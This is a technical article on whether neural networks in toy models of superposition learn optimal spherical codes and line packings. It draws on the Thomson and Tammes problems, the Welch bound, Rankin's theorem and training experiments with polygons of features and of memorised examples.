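# Whether trained networks reach optimal spherical codes and subspace packings

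## What counts as an optimal arrangement of vectors

A neural network turns each input into a list of d numbers, its activations, which are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of Martin Luther King in a text, as a direction in that space, and call the property a feature. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a network that represents more than d features must use some directions that are not perpendicular to each other. Choosing those directions well resembles the old geometric problems of spreading n points over a sphere, or n lines through its centre, so that they are as far apart as possible. Small trained networks sometimes arrive at pentagons, tetrahedra and other figures familiar from those problems. Whether they reach the best arrangement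 depends on how "best" is defined, and mathematicians use several definitions that often favour different arrangements.

### Features, superposition and the toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the question its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They define a linear representation as one in which each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. They do not fully define "feature", but lean towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of its own.

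Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Two mathematical results make this plausible. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that a long vector with few nonzero entries can often be recovered from far fewer measurements than it has entries. However, features in superposition can interfere with each other. The overlap of two unit vectors is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. If feature i is active and a later layer reads along the direction of feature j, the layer picks up a false signal proportional to the overlap of the two directions. This interference is rare when the features are rarely active at the same time.

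Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built a small one whose features they chose themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and n columns compresses x into a hidden vector h = Wx. The transpose of the same matrix expands h back to n numbers, a bias b shifts them, and the function ReLU replaces every negative number by zero:

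x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between x and x′, summed over the features, weighting each feature i by its importance Iᵢ. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, and note that across several studies the trained biases are nearly equal and slightly negative.

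When a model has five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the arrangement it learns depends on sparsity. When all features are usually active, training gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features form two opposite pairs. At 90%, all five form a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model is linear and keeps only the d most important features at every sparsity, where d is the number of hidden dimensions.

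The loss formula explains the difference. Very sparse inputs mostly have one active feature or none. For a single active feature of strength 1, the loss has two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first part falls as the model represents more features. The second part penalises interference, but only interference that survives the ReLU. The linear model's penalty is (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², which penalises negative overlap as heavily as positive. With the ReLU, negative overlap adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias removes the penalty for small positive overlaps as well. Only the interference part can vary if all features matter equally, the bias is zero and every represented feature has a vector of length 1. Elhage and colleagues identify this case as a generalised Thomson problem, a question about charges on a sphere.

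### Points on a sphere: Thomson and Tammes

The original question, which came from J. J. Thomson's 1904 model of the atom, is which arrangement of n equal charges on an ordinary sphere has the lowest total energy. The energy is the sum of 1/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs. A common generalisation, the Riesz energy, raises the distance to a power p, so p = 1 gives Thomson's case.

In 1930 the Dutch botanist Tammes, studying the exit pores on pollen grains, asked how to place n points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. A finite set of points on a sphere in any number of dimensions is called a spherical code. An optimal code maximizes the smallest angle between two points, which is equivalent to minimizing the largest overlap. This criterion depends only on the closest pair, unlike the Thomson energy, to which every pair contributes.

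As the exponent p goes to infinity, the nearest pairs dominate the energy and the lowest-energy arrangement tends to an optimal code, a fact that Zörlein and Bossert (2014) use in *Coherence Optimization and Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes*. At finite p, the lowest-energy arrangement can differ from the optimal code, even for a few points. Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor (2026) collect the known cases in *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere*. For five points, the triangular bipyramid (two poles and an equilateral triangle on the equator) has the lowest energy up to p ≈ 15.048, and a pyramid with a square base has the lowest energy just above that value. For eight points, the lowest-energy arrangement is always a square antiprism (two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees), but its height changes with p. Their equations give a smallest angle of about 71.7° for Thomson's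 energy and 74.9° for the optimal code, compared with 70.5° for the cube, the most symmetric candidate.

The gap is wider for seven points. The Thomson solution is the pentagonal bipyramid, whose neighbouring equatorial points are 72° apart. The best seven-point code, which Schütte and van der Waerden proved optimal in 1951, has a minimum angle of about 77.9°.

Charges in the Thomson problem repel at every distance, but the toy model's interference term, at zero bias, is zero once two vectors are at least 90° apart. A trained model could therefore settle on an arrangement other than Thomson's without a higher loss on inputs with one active feature.

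### Lines through the centre: coherence and the Welch bound

The coherence of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. Taking the absolute value treats a vector and its negative as the same line, so minimising the coherence of n vectors means spreading n lines as far apart as possible.

Coherence has a floor, the Welch bound, which applies whenever n is greater than d:

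coherence ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

To prove the bound, let W be the matrix whose columns are the n unit vectors, and let G = WᵀW be the matrix of their overlaps. G has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because the vectors lie in d dimensions. The squared entries of G have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum is at least n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squared overlaps of distinct vectors sum to at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d. There are n(n − 1) such entries, so their average is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, and taking the square root gives the bound.

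This argument uses two inequalities. The first, the Cauchy–Schwarz step, is exact when the d eigenvalues are all equal, which means that WWᵀ = (n/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a set is called a tight frame, and its vectors' squared components along any direction sum to n/d. The second, the last step, is exact when all overlaps have the same absolute value. A set of unit vectors that meets both conditions is an equiangular tight frame. Only these sets reach the Welch bound, as Casazza and Haas (2016) recall in *On the Rigidity of Geometric and Spectral Properties of Grassmannian Frames*. Three vectors at 120° in the plane are a simple example, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues use to store red, green and blue in two dimensions. Each pair has overlap −1/2, and its absolute value equals the Welch bound of 1/2 for n = 3 and d = 2.

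Unit vectors form a tight frame exactly when their mean squared overlap is as low as possible, but tightness does not guarantee a low maximum overlap. Zörlein and Bossert point out that engineers have used the phrase "meeting the Welch bound" under two conventions, one for the root mean square of the overlaps and the other for their maximum. The first convention includes every tight frame of unit vectors, even two copies of the same set of perpendicular axes, whose maximum overlap is 1.

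Equiangular tight frames are rare. In real space they exist only if n ≤ d(d + 1)/2. Each vector w defines a symmetric matrix wwᵀ, and the inner product of two such matrices is the squared overlap of their vectors. If all these squared overlaps equal one number below 1, the n matrices are linearly independent. The space of symmetric d × d matrices has dimension d(d + 1)/2, so n cannot be larger than that. The limit is 3 vectors in the plane, 6 in three dimensions and 5,050 in a hundred.

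Staying under the limit does not guarantee that a set of vectors can reach the Welch bound. Six lines in three dimensions reach it, as the six long diagonals of an icosahedron, with coherence 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. For five lines the bound drops to 0.408, but the best possible set is five of those six diagonals, so the coherence is still 0.447. Casazza and Haas report that every optimal set of five lines in real three-dimensional space is equiangular and none is tight. Minimizing the largest overlap can therefore require an uneven spread of energy. Above the limit, the orthoplex bound of 1/√d sets a stricter floor.

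### Where the yardsticks disagree

The difference between points and lines is easiest to see in the plane. The best n-point code on a circle is the regular polygon, with neighbouring points 360°/n apart. In the best arrangement of n lines, neighbouring lines are 180°/n apart, which gives a coherence of cos(180°/n).

| n | Polygon's smallest angle as points | Polygon's coherence | Best possible coherence | Welch bound |
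|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 120° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.612 |
| 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.866 | 0.632 |

The pentagon is optimal both as a spherical code and as a packing of lines. Its points are 72° apart, and its lines are evenly spaced at 36° because the negative of each vertex falls midway between two other vertices. It misses the Welch bound by a wide margin, because only equiangular tight frames meet that bound, and in the plane they have at most three vectors. Judging a trained pentagon by the Welch bound alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that training had failed.

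The square and the regular hexagon are each optimal as planar point codes of their size. As sets of lines they are as bad as possible, because opposite vertices lie on the same line, which makes the coherence 1. Likewise, an opposite pair is the best two-point code in any dimension but the worst pair of lines. The best two lines in the plane are perpendicular. In one dimension there is only one line, and the toy model learns the opposite pair there when it stores two sparse features. Every regular polygon is a tight frame, so tightness does not distinguish a triangle from a hexagon.

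The literature does not always distinguish packing points on a sphere from packing lines through the origin. Heredia Conde and Loffeld (2017), in *Fast Approximate Construction of Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes*, describe packing a given number of lines as equivalent to packing the same number of points, but the square is a counterexample. A set of n lines corresponds instead to 2n points in opposite pairs. Cohn's *Small spherical and projective codes* treats the two as separate problems and lists the best known arrangements for each.

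Which problem applies to a network depends on its readout. A ReLU discards negative interference, so the point problem matches the toy model more closely. The line problem fits a linear readout or features that take both signs.

Point arrangements with identical averages can have quite different worst overlaps. Kryvonos and colleagues compare three sets of ten points in four dimensions. The first is the Petersen code, which consists of the midpoints of the ten edges of a regular simplex (the four-dimensional analogue of the tetrahedron), scaled out to the sphere. The second consists of two regular pentagons in perpendicular planes, and the third consists of the simplex's five vertices and their opposites. The table is derived from the overlaps they list. Its last column sums the squares of one vector's positive overlaps with the others, which is the toy model's penalty for interference at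 zero bias.

| Ten points in four dimensions | Mean squared overlap | Largest overlap | Coherence | Squared positive overlap per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen code | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Two perpendicular pentagons | 0.167 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.191 |
| Simplex and its opposites | 0.167 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.250 |

All three are tight and have the same mean squared overlap. Bachoc and Vallentin proved in 2009 that the Petersen code is the optimal code, and it also has the lowest charge of the three. The pair of pentagons has lower coherence and a lower charge in the toy model than the simplex and its opposites, but its largest overlap is larger. Cohn and Woo had conjectured that, for every repulsion energy in a broad class, either the Petersen code or the pair of pentagons would have the lowest energy. Cohn has since found an energy in that class for which the simplex and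 its opposites have a lower value than both.

### Why so many arrangements tie at 90 degrees

In 1955, Rankin found the largest possible minimum angle between n unit vectors in d dimensions for every n up to 2d. *New spherical codes by tuning an annealing solver* (Vahteristo, 2026) summarizes Rankin's result. The regular simplex is optimal up to n = d + 1, and the largest minimum angle is exactly 90° for every n from d + 2 to 2d.

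No set of d + 2 vectors in d dimensions can have every pair more than 90° apart. If one did, all its overlaps would be negative. Projecting all but one of the vectors onto the space perpendicular to the remaining one subtracts a positive number from each overlap among them, which leaves d + 1 vectors in d − 1 dimensions with overlaps that are still negative. Repeating this step eventually gives three numbers on a line whose pairwise products are all negative, which is impossible because two of any three nonzero numbers share a sign. Up to 2d vectors can, however, achieve a minimum angle of 90° if they lie at the ends of d perpendicular axes.

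Between those ends, many different arrangements are optimal. A set with no acute angles splits into groups that lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so vectors in different groups stay 90° apart however each group is arranged. For example, five points in three dimensions form an optimal code if two are at opposite poles and the other three are on the equator, at least 90° apart. The triangular bipyramid and the octahedron with one corner missing both meet this condition, but only the bipyramid minimises the Thomson energy.

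Six points in four dimensions tie in a similar way. Two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes have a minimum angle of 90°, and so does a tetrahedron combined with an opposite pair on the remaining axis, so the two arrangements are equally good spherical codes. But the triangles form a tight frame with coherence 1/2, while the other set is not tight and has coherence 1. The optimal code is not unique until n reaches 2d, when the only solution is an opposite pair of points on each of d perpendicular axes.

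These ties carry over to the toy model. If its feature vectors are unit vectors with no acute angles between them and the bias is zero, the model perfectly reconstructs every input with one active feature, because any interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. The loss on such inputs is therefore zero for every arrangement in the family. If training favors one arrangement, the cause must be inputs with two or more active features, or the path that training takes. Elhage and colleagues found models that combine small polytopes in perpendicular subspaces. By Rankin's theorem, such a combination can be an optimal code for n up to 2d without being the only one.

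### Which arrangements are proved optimal

A trained network's failure to match a proved optimum is a different finding from its failure to match the best known arrangement. Work on the Thomson problem in three dimensions progressed quickly in 2026. Older proofs covered 2 to 6 charges and 12. The solutions for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 charges are, respectively, the opposite pair, equilateral triangle, tetrahedron, octahedron and icosahedron, which minimize Riesz energy for every positive exponent. Schwartz published a computer-assisted proof for five charges in 2013.

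Shen (2026), in *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson*, proves that the pentagonal bipyramid is the unique solution for seven particles. Kuznetsov and Sahinidis had already certified this by computer, but only to within numerical tolerance. Shen sorts arrangements by which pairs interact weakly, shows that any optimal arrangement must lie in a neighbourhood of the bipyramid, and then shows that no other arrangement in that neighbourhood is as good.

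The eight-charge proof by Kryvonos and colleagues covers Thomson's energy and all other positive exponents. They replace the energy with a polynomial that never exceeds it and equals it at the four distances found in the antiprism. They then only need to show that the antiprism minimises the polynomial, which they do by checking an algebraic identity on 111 intervals covering exponents from 0 to 124. A separate geometric argument handles larger exponents. The main ideas came from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The three mathematicians simplified the proof, cut its computer-assisted part by more than 99.9%, and had every step checked in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs.

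The same paper lists further proofs from 2026 for nine, ten and thirty-two charges. AI models wrote some of these as well. Claude Fable 5.1, directed by Kim DongGyu, generated the Lean proof for thirty-two. Eleven charges is now the smallest case missing from the list. For large numbers of charges, there are only records of the lowest energies found so far. *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles* (Amore and Wales, 2026) improved on earlier records by combining symmetry with moves between neighbouring numbers of charges.

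| Problem | Proved | Best found by computer or construction |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson, three dimensions | 2–10, 12 and 32 charges | 11, 13–31, and above 32 |
| Tammes, three dimensions | up to 14 points, and 24 | 15–23, and above 24 |
| Codes in 4 to 32 dimensions, with more than 2d and at most 1,024 points | 17 cases | all others |

*Z-Opt* (Shigenaga, Iimori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Tammes problem is solved for up to 14 points and for 24. Robinson proved the case of 24 in 1961, and Musin and Tarasov proved 13 in 2012 and 14 in 2015. Fejes Tóth's general bound settles 3, 4, 6 and 12 points, because the triangle, tetrahedron, octahedron and icosahedron meet it exactly.

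In higher dimensions, proofs of optimality exist mostly for exceptionally symmetric sets of points. *The Tammes Problem in Rⁿ and Linear Programming Method* (2024) presents a proof for the 600-cell, a four-dimensional polytope with 120 vertices, that uses a single polynomial to rule out any better code. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, added proofs for 56 points in 20 dimensions and for 50 and 77 points in 21. Vahteristo counts 29,670 combinations of n points and d dimensions in which d is between 3 and 32 and n is more than 2d and at most 1,024. Only 26 of these have a proven optimum, nine of them in three dimensions.

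For the rest, the reference is Cohn's *Table of spherical codes* (2024), which continues the work of Sloane's *Spherical Codes*, a library whose entries Sloane labels "putatively optimal". Some of these records are easier to beat than others. In October 2026 Vahteristo beat 4,577 of them with one fairly simple program, after tuning its settings for each case and running it for a minute at a time. Cohn had already flagged nearly three quarters of the beaten entries as needing more optimisation. In three dimensions, even longer runs improved no record with fewer than 250 points. AI agents now take part in this kind of search too. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) sets them the open task of finding better arrangements for the 50-point Tammes problem. Success would raise the record without proving the new arrangement optimal.

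The programs that set these records reduce the largest overlap indirectly. Vahteristo's program minimises a smooth substitute, (1/β) log Σ exp(β·overlap), in which every pair counts a little when β is small and only the pairs with the largest overlaps count when β is large. It raises β in steps, perturbs the points, lowers β and starts again. Training a toy model instead uses a loss with a fixed balance between common and extreme overlaps, and a single run usually ends at the first stable arrangement it finds. If the smallest angle in a trained set of vectors is below the record, it is below the optimum by at least as much. With hundreds of features, even a set that matches the record may be some way from the optimum.

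## Five to eight features in a plane

In two dimensions the regular n-gon is the optimal spherical code for every n, so any gap between a trained model and the optimum is easy to see. The toy model is also simple enough here to solve almost completely if only one feature is active at a time. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) provides most of this solution, so we can ask separately whether the loss favours the regular polygon and whether training finds it.

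### The exact loss with one active feature

Chen and colleagues analyse inputs with exactly one active feature. All n features are equally important and equally likely to be active, and the strength x of the active feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is the limit of extreme sparsity, ignoring inputs with no active feature.

Suppose feature i is active. The output for another feature j should be zero, but the model computes ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)x + bⱼ). If the bias is negative and the inner product positive, the output stays at zero until x reaches −bⱼ/(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) and then rises in a straight line. Squaring it and averaging over x gives (Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)³/(3Wᵢ·Wⱼ). The same kind of integral gives the error in feature i's own output. For a regular n-gon whose vectors all have length ℓ and bias b, the whole loss becomes

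L = ⅓[(1 − ℓ²)² − 3(1 − ℓ²)b + 3b² + b³/ℓ⁴ + b³/ℓ² + Σ(ℓ² cos θ + b)³/(ℓ² cos θ)],

where the sum runs over the other vertices, at angle θ, that are close enough for ℓ² cos θ to exceed −b.

A feature that the model leaves out, with a zero vector and a negative bias, adds 1/(3n) to the loss. It adds slightly less if its bias is 1/(2n), because the model then always outputs the feature's average value.

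As a polygon gains vertices, neighbouring vectors overlap more, so the bias must be more negative to filter out the interference. Longer vectors compensate for the bias when a feature is strongly active, but weak activations produce no output. The cut-off is a feature strength of 0.21 in the best pentagon, 0.35 in the hexagon and 0.54 in the octagon.

### Which polygons are stationary points

Training can settle only at a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In a regular polygon, the derivative of the loss is the same for every angle by symmetry. Since the angles must add up to 360°, small changes in them do not change the loss to first order. Two polynomial equations remain, one for the common length and one for the common bias. Chen and colleagues solved these numerically for five, six, seven and eight vertices, and treated the square separately because the loss has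 a kink there. They also proved that each of these polygons remains stationary when the model has additional features that it does not represent.

For more than eight features, they conjecture that the regular n-gon is stationary only if n is a multiple of 4. They checked every n from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of 4 and found no solution to the two equations. For multiples of 4 up to 204, they plotted the equations and found a solution each time. If the conjecture is right, the optimal code for nine points, the regular 9-gon, is not a stationary point of the loss, so training could not converge to it.

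However, their equations assume that interference from every neighbour within 90° passes the ReLU. In a nonagon, the outermost of these neighbours is 80° away and has an overlap of only 0.17, so the assumption forces the bias close to zero, which does not fit any of the other terms. If only the 40° neighbours interfere, a length of about 1.617 and a bias of about −1.542 satisfy both equations. A regular nonagon is therefore stationary after all, and the conjecture is too strong as stated.

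A polygon can be stationary without having the lowest loss. The next table compares each n-gon with the smaller polygon that has the lowest loss, which leaves out one or more features and gives each of them a bias of 1/(2n). Chen and colleagues report the lengths and biases for five to eight features and the losses for the first two polygons. The remaining entries follow from their formula.

| Features | Length | Bias | Loss of the regular n-gon | Loss of the best smaller polygon |
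|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.0158 | 0.0567 (square) |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.0482 | 0.0618 (pentagon) |
| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 0.0833 | 0.0838 (hexagon) |
| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 0.1155 | 0.1106 (heptagon) |
| 9 | 1.617 | −1.542 | 0.1434 | 0.1327 (heptagon) |

Of these polygons, the optimal code has the lowest loss for five, six and seven features, though only barely for seven. With eight features, dropping one and arranging the other seven as a heptagon gives a lower loss than the octagon, so the octagon cannot be the minimum even though it is the optimal code for eight points. An irregular arrangement might have a lower loss still, since nobody has classified all the stationary points. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point more generally: geometric bounds limit the possible arrangements but don't predict which one training selects.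 It cites a model with a quadratic objective that favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms several small polytopes.

### How training moves between polygons

For six features in a plane, Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of stationary points, all based on squares, pentagons and hexagons. The hexagon has the lowest loss, 0.04819. A pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.06874 if that feature's bias is negative.

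Each stationary point also has a local learning coefficient, which measures its complexity. Roughly, it describes how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss near its value at that point. In the simplest cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small move raises the loss. A model with six features has 12 weights and 6 biases, so there are 18 directions in total. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and a coefficient of 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the unused feature can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7.

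The coefficient matters in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters instead of following one path through them. With T training examples, a region around a stationary point has a probability of roughly exp(−F), where

F ≈ T·L + λ log T + constant,

Here L is the loss, λ is the local learning coefficient, and T is the number of examples. When T is small, the pentagon is favored because its lower complexity outweighs its higher loss. As T grows, the loss term dominates and the hexagon is favored. The formula predicts the switch at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual distribution, they saw it between 600 and 700.

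Gradient descent behaved differently. The models started from a square with a little noise and trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the hexagon to dominate the Bayesian distribution. The loss stayed on a plateau for a long time, then dropped suddenly to the next one, and each plateau matched a stationary point in the catalogue. In a typical run, the model first held a square with only three working vertices, because the fourth had a bias so negative that its output never fired. The loss at this stage was about 0.153. It fell to 0.104 when all four vertices worked, and to 0.069 when a fifth vector grew and the square became a pentagon. Only a minority of the 30 random seeds produced such a drop.

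In another 400 runs, Chen and colleagues started from parameters sampled from the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples. The loss of some pentagons fell slightly, to 0.062, when the unused sixth feature acquired a positive bias. No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

The loss formula suggests why. If the sixth feature has a negative bias and a short enough vector, its output never fires and its vector triggers no other output. Small changes to its parameters then don't affect the loss, so the gradient with respect to them is zero. If its bias has risen to 1/12, its output fires but also picks up interference from all five vertices. Suppose the pentagon stays fixed and the sixth vector grows from zero to a small length ε. Better reconstruction of the sixth feature lowers 18L by about 1.75ε²,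 while the interference raises it by about 3.43ε². The loss therefore rises, although a much longer vector would lower it if the other five moved aside.

Each observed drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated learning coefficient. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that jumps during training follow the same order as the Bayesian switches, from simple arrangements with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss. That pattern does not hold for every method of training and measurement. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) studied six features of unequal importance in two dimensions, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The estimated coefficient fell by a factor of 3.3 at the main transition, around step 250, but this fall is measured from the initial weights, not from an earlier polygon on which training had settled.

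### Why a hexagon is rare in practice

Elhage and colleagues obtained hexagons from three pairs of correlated features, with the two members of each pair side by side. They add in passing, without specifying a sparsity, that models "will not embed 6 independent features as a hexagon". If this remark is about the lowest-loss arrangement, it conflicts with the exact result in the sparse limit. Differences in feature sparsity, initialisation or optimiser could explain the conflict.

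Sparsity changes which polygon is best. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Neubauer and Assis repeated the six-feature experiment at ten levels of sparsity. At each level they ran 200 random seeds for each of two starting arrangements. Every input had at least one active feature, and each of the others was zero with probability S. The hexagon had the lowest loss at every tested S from 0.964 upwards. At 0.938 the best solution was a pentagon with one axis of symmetry, at 0.892 pentagons and squares were about equally good, and at 0.811 various kinds of square had the lowest loss.

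The share of inputs with two or more active features rises from about 17% at 0.964 to about 27% at 0.938. Six independent features produce the same shares among their non-empty inputs when each is active about 7% to 11% of the time. Elhage and colleagues ran their five-feature pentagon experiment with each feature active 5% of the time, which would still be in the hexagon's range.

This conversion is only a rough guide, because Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1. With such features, a hexagon with vectors of length √2 and a bias of −1 perfectly reconstructs any feature that is active alone, because that feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 1 − 1 = 0. If strengths vary between 0 and 1, the same hexagon outputs 0 for every activation below one half and has a loss of 0.083, worse than a pentagon with one feature missing. Even the best hexagon has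 a smaller advantage when strengths vary, so the range of sparsity in which it is better may be narrower.

The starting point mattered a lot even where the hexagon was clearly best. Runs that Neubauer and Assis started from a noisy square seldom reached the hexagon. Many ended with one or more dead features, which had begun with a short vector and a strongly negative bias and never recovered. In a few extra runs, raising the step size from 0.005 to 0.05 produced hexagons more often. This fits the account above, in which small steps cannot get the sixth feature started.

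Jain (2025) isolated the effect of the starting weights more directly in *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*. Models trained on six equally important features, each active about 5.7% of the time, learned a pentagon from some seeds and a hexagon from others. Jain took a seed that had led to a pentagon and changed only the initial weights of the one feature the model had failed to learn, replacing them with that feature's initial weights from a hexagon seed. The model then learned a hexagon.

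The optimiser mattered too, though Jain gives no counts of how often each outcome occurred. Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all adapt their step sizes, could each produce either polygon, but the seeds that led to a hexagon differed between them. Plain stochastic gradient descent left features unlearned at every setting Jain tried. Chen and colleagues reached pentagons with it from a noisy square, so this is hardly a general limit of the method.

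Jain also offers a theoretical reason for the pentagon, based on a notebook by Tom Henighan of Anthropic. The derivation balances the loss from ignored features against interference between neighbouring ones, and the optimum is five represented features, however many the input contains. Jain says that it makes simplifying assumptions, and such assumptions can change which arrangement is best. With every vector fixed at length 1 and every bias at zero, the exact loss for six features is 0.109 for a pentagon with one left out, 0.111 for a square with two left out and 0.167 for a hexagon. When lengths and biases can adjust, the hexagon's loss falls to 0.048, the lowest of the three by a wide margin. The toy model itself therefore does not limit the number of represented features to five.

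The evidence best supports a weaker version of the remark by Elhage and colleagues. Six sparse, independent features can form a hexagon, which beats every other known arrangement in the sparse limit, but training from ordinary starting points often stops at a pentagon. At lower sparsity, the pentagon is better. The sparsity behind the original remark is unknown, so we can't tell whether training failed to find a better hexagon or the pentagon was the better arrangement.

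### One rarer feature, and the best of several runs

The pentagon persists only if its five features are similar enough. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and then varied how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from that feature as it became more common and towards it as it became rarer. The pentagon changed shape smoothly until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. Beyond that point, the best solution dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four in two perpendicular pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

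The switch from a deformed pentagon to a square is abrupt because the two arrangements have separate loss curves that cross. Past the crossing, training can still stop at the deformed pentagon, but the square has lower loss.

How rare the feature must be depends on how often features are active together. When only one is active at a time, the formula of Chen and colleagues implies that even an undeformed pentagon beats the square until the odd feature is nearly five times rarer than the others. In the trained models, half that ratio was enough to favor the square. So at a density of 5%, inputs with several active features are already common enough to matter, and results from the one-feature limit do not apply exactly.

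Gradient descent has trouble moving between arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. They found models with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimise than those with three. The discarded runs were still useful for tracing the loss curves of the suboptimal arrangements.

Selecting the best run gives a better estimate of which arrangement minimises the loss, but little information about what a single run usually finds. It can still miss the minimum if good starting points are rare, as they were for the hexagon in Neubauer and Assis's runs.

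### Polygons of memorised examples

In all these cases the vertices of the polygon are features, but with little training data they can be individual training examples instead. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues gave the toy model 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. They set each feature to zero with probability 0.999, rescaled every input to length 1, and varied the number of training examples, T.

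On small datasets the feature vectors were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors Wx of the T training examples formed a regular T-gon. The model had memorised the examples and arranged them as the optimal code for T points. This happened for T well above seven or eight, the number of vertices at which polygons of features stop being advantageous.

The difference arises because a feature's strength can vary, so a strongly negative bias loses information, whereas a memorised example always has full strength. If the examples share no active features, the model can reproduce each one perfectly by giving its hidden vector a squared length of 1/(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between neighbours, and making the biases just negative enough to silence the neighbours. For six examples, this gives the length √2 and bias −1 of the binary hexagon, and for 30 it gives a length of 6.8. Henighan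 and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, the model could memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length in this way.

Vectors that don't form a regular polygon can still give perfect reconstruction if they are long enough to separate the closest pair. But among arrangements of equal-length vectors, the regular polygon needs the shortest vectors, because it has the largest minimum angle. Henighan and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours short vectors. This may be why their models came so close to the optimal code.

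On large datasets, by contrast, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the rest. Under the exact one-feature loss, a heptagon has the lowest loss of any regular polygon with up to nine vertices whenever there are seven or more features. Several differences could explain why a pentagon formed instead, including the rescaled inputs, the difficulty of optimising in two dimensions and the weight decay, which penalises the longer vectors that a heptagon needs.

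Between the two regimes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear shape, and the loss on new data rose before falling again. This is double descent, in which more training data temporarily makes a model worse. Two outside researchers replicated the main findings. One of them, Adam Jermyn, needed about 20,000 examples before the features formed a pentagon, compared with 5,000 in the original experiment, and neither side could explain the difference. In Jermyn's runs at different sparsities, the transition occurred once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times.

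Jermyn also found that examples and features can share one polygon. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, repeating a single example five times was enough for the model to memorise it. That example took one vertex of the pentagon, and ordinary features took the other four. With more than five repeated examples, five of them took all the vertices, displacing the features.

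## Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

In a plane, all the features must share one figure. With more dimensions, a model can divide its features into groups that do not interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues found such groups when they trained models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. The vectors in each group form a small figure known from classical packing problems. Whether the whole set of vectors is also a good packing in thirty dimensions depends on how many features the model stores.

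### Plateaus at one and one half

All 400 features were independent, equally important and equally likely to be zero. Only the sparsity S varied between models. According to Elhage and colleagues, as long as there are far more features than dimensions, the number of features has almost no effect on the result, and doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the model stores.

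The sum of the squared lengths of all the feature vectors is roughly the number of features stored, because a stored feature has a length near 1 and an ignored one a length near 0. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the dimensions per feature. This ratio falls unevenly as sparsity rises. It stays near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. Where it is near 1/2, the features come in opposite pairs, each pair on its own axis, so thirty dimensions hold about sixty features.

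When every feature is always active, the model can do no better than keep a thirty-dimensional subspace of the inputs, and with identical features any such subspace works equally well. The squared lengths then add up to 30 but are spread over all 400 features, so the upper plateau does not mean that thirty features each get a separate dimension.

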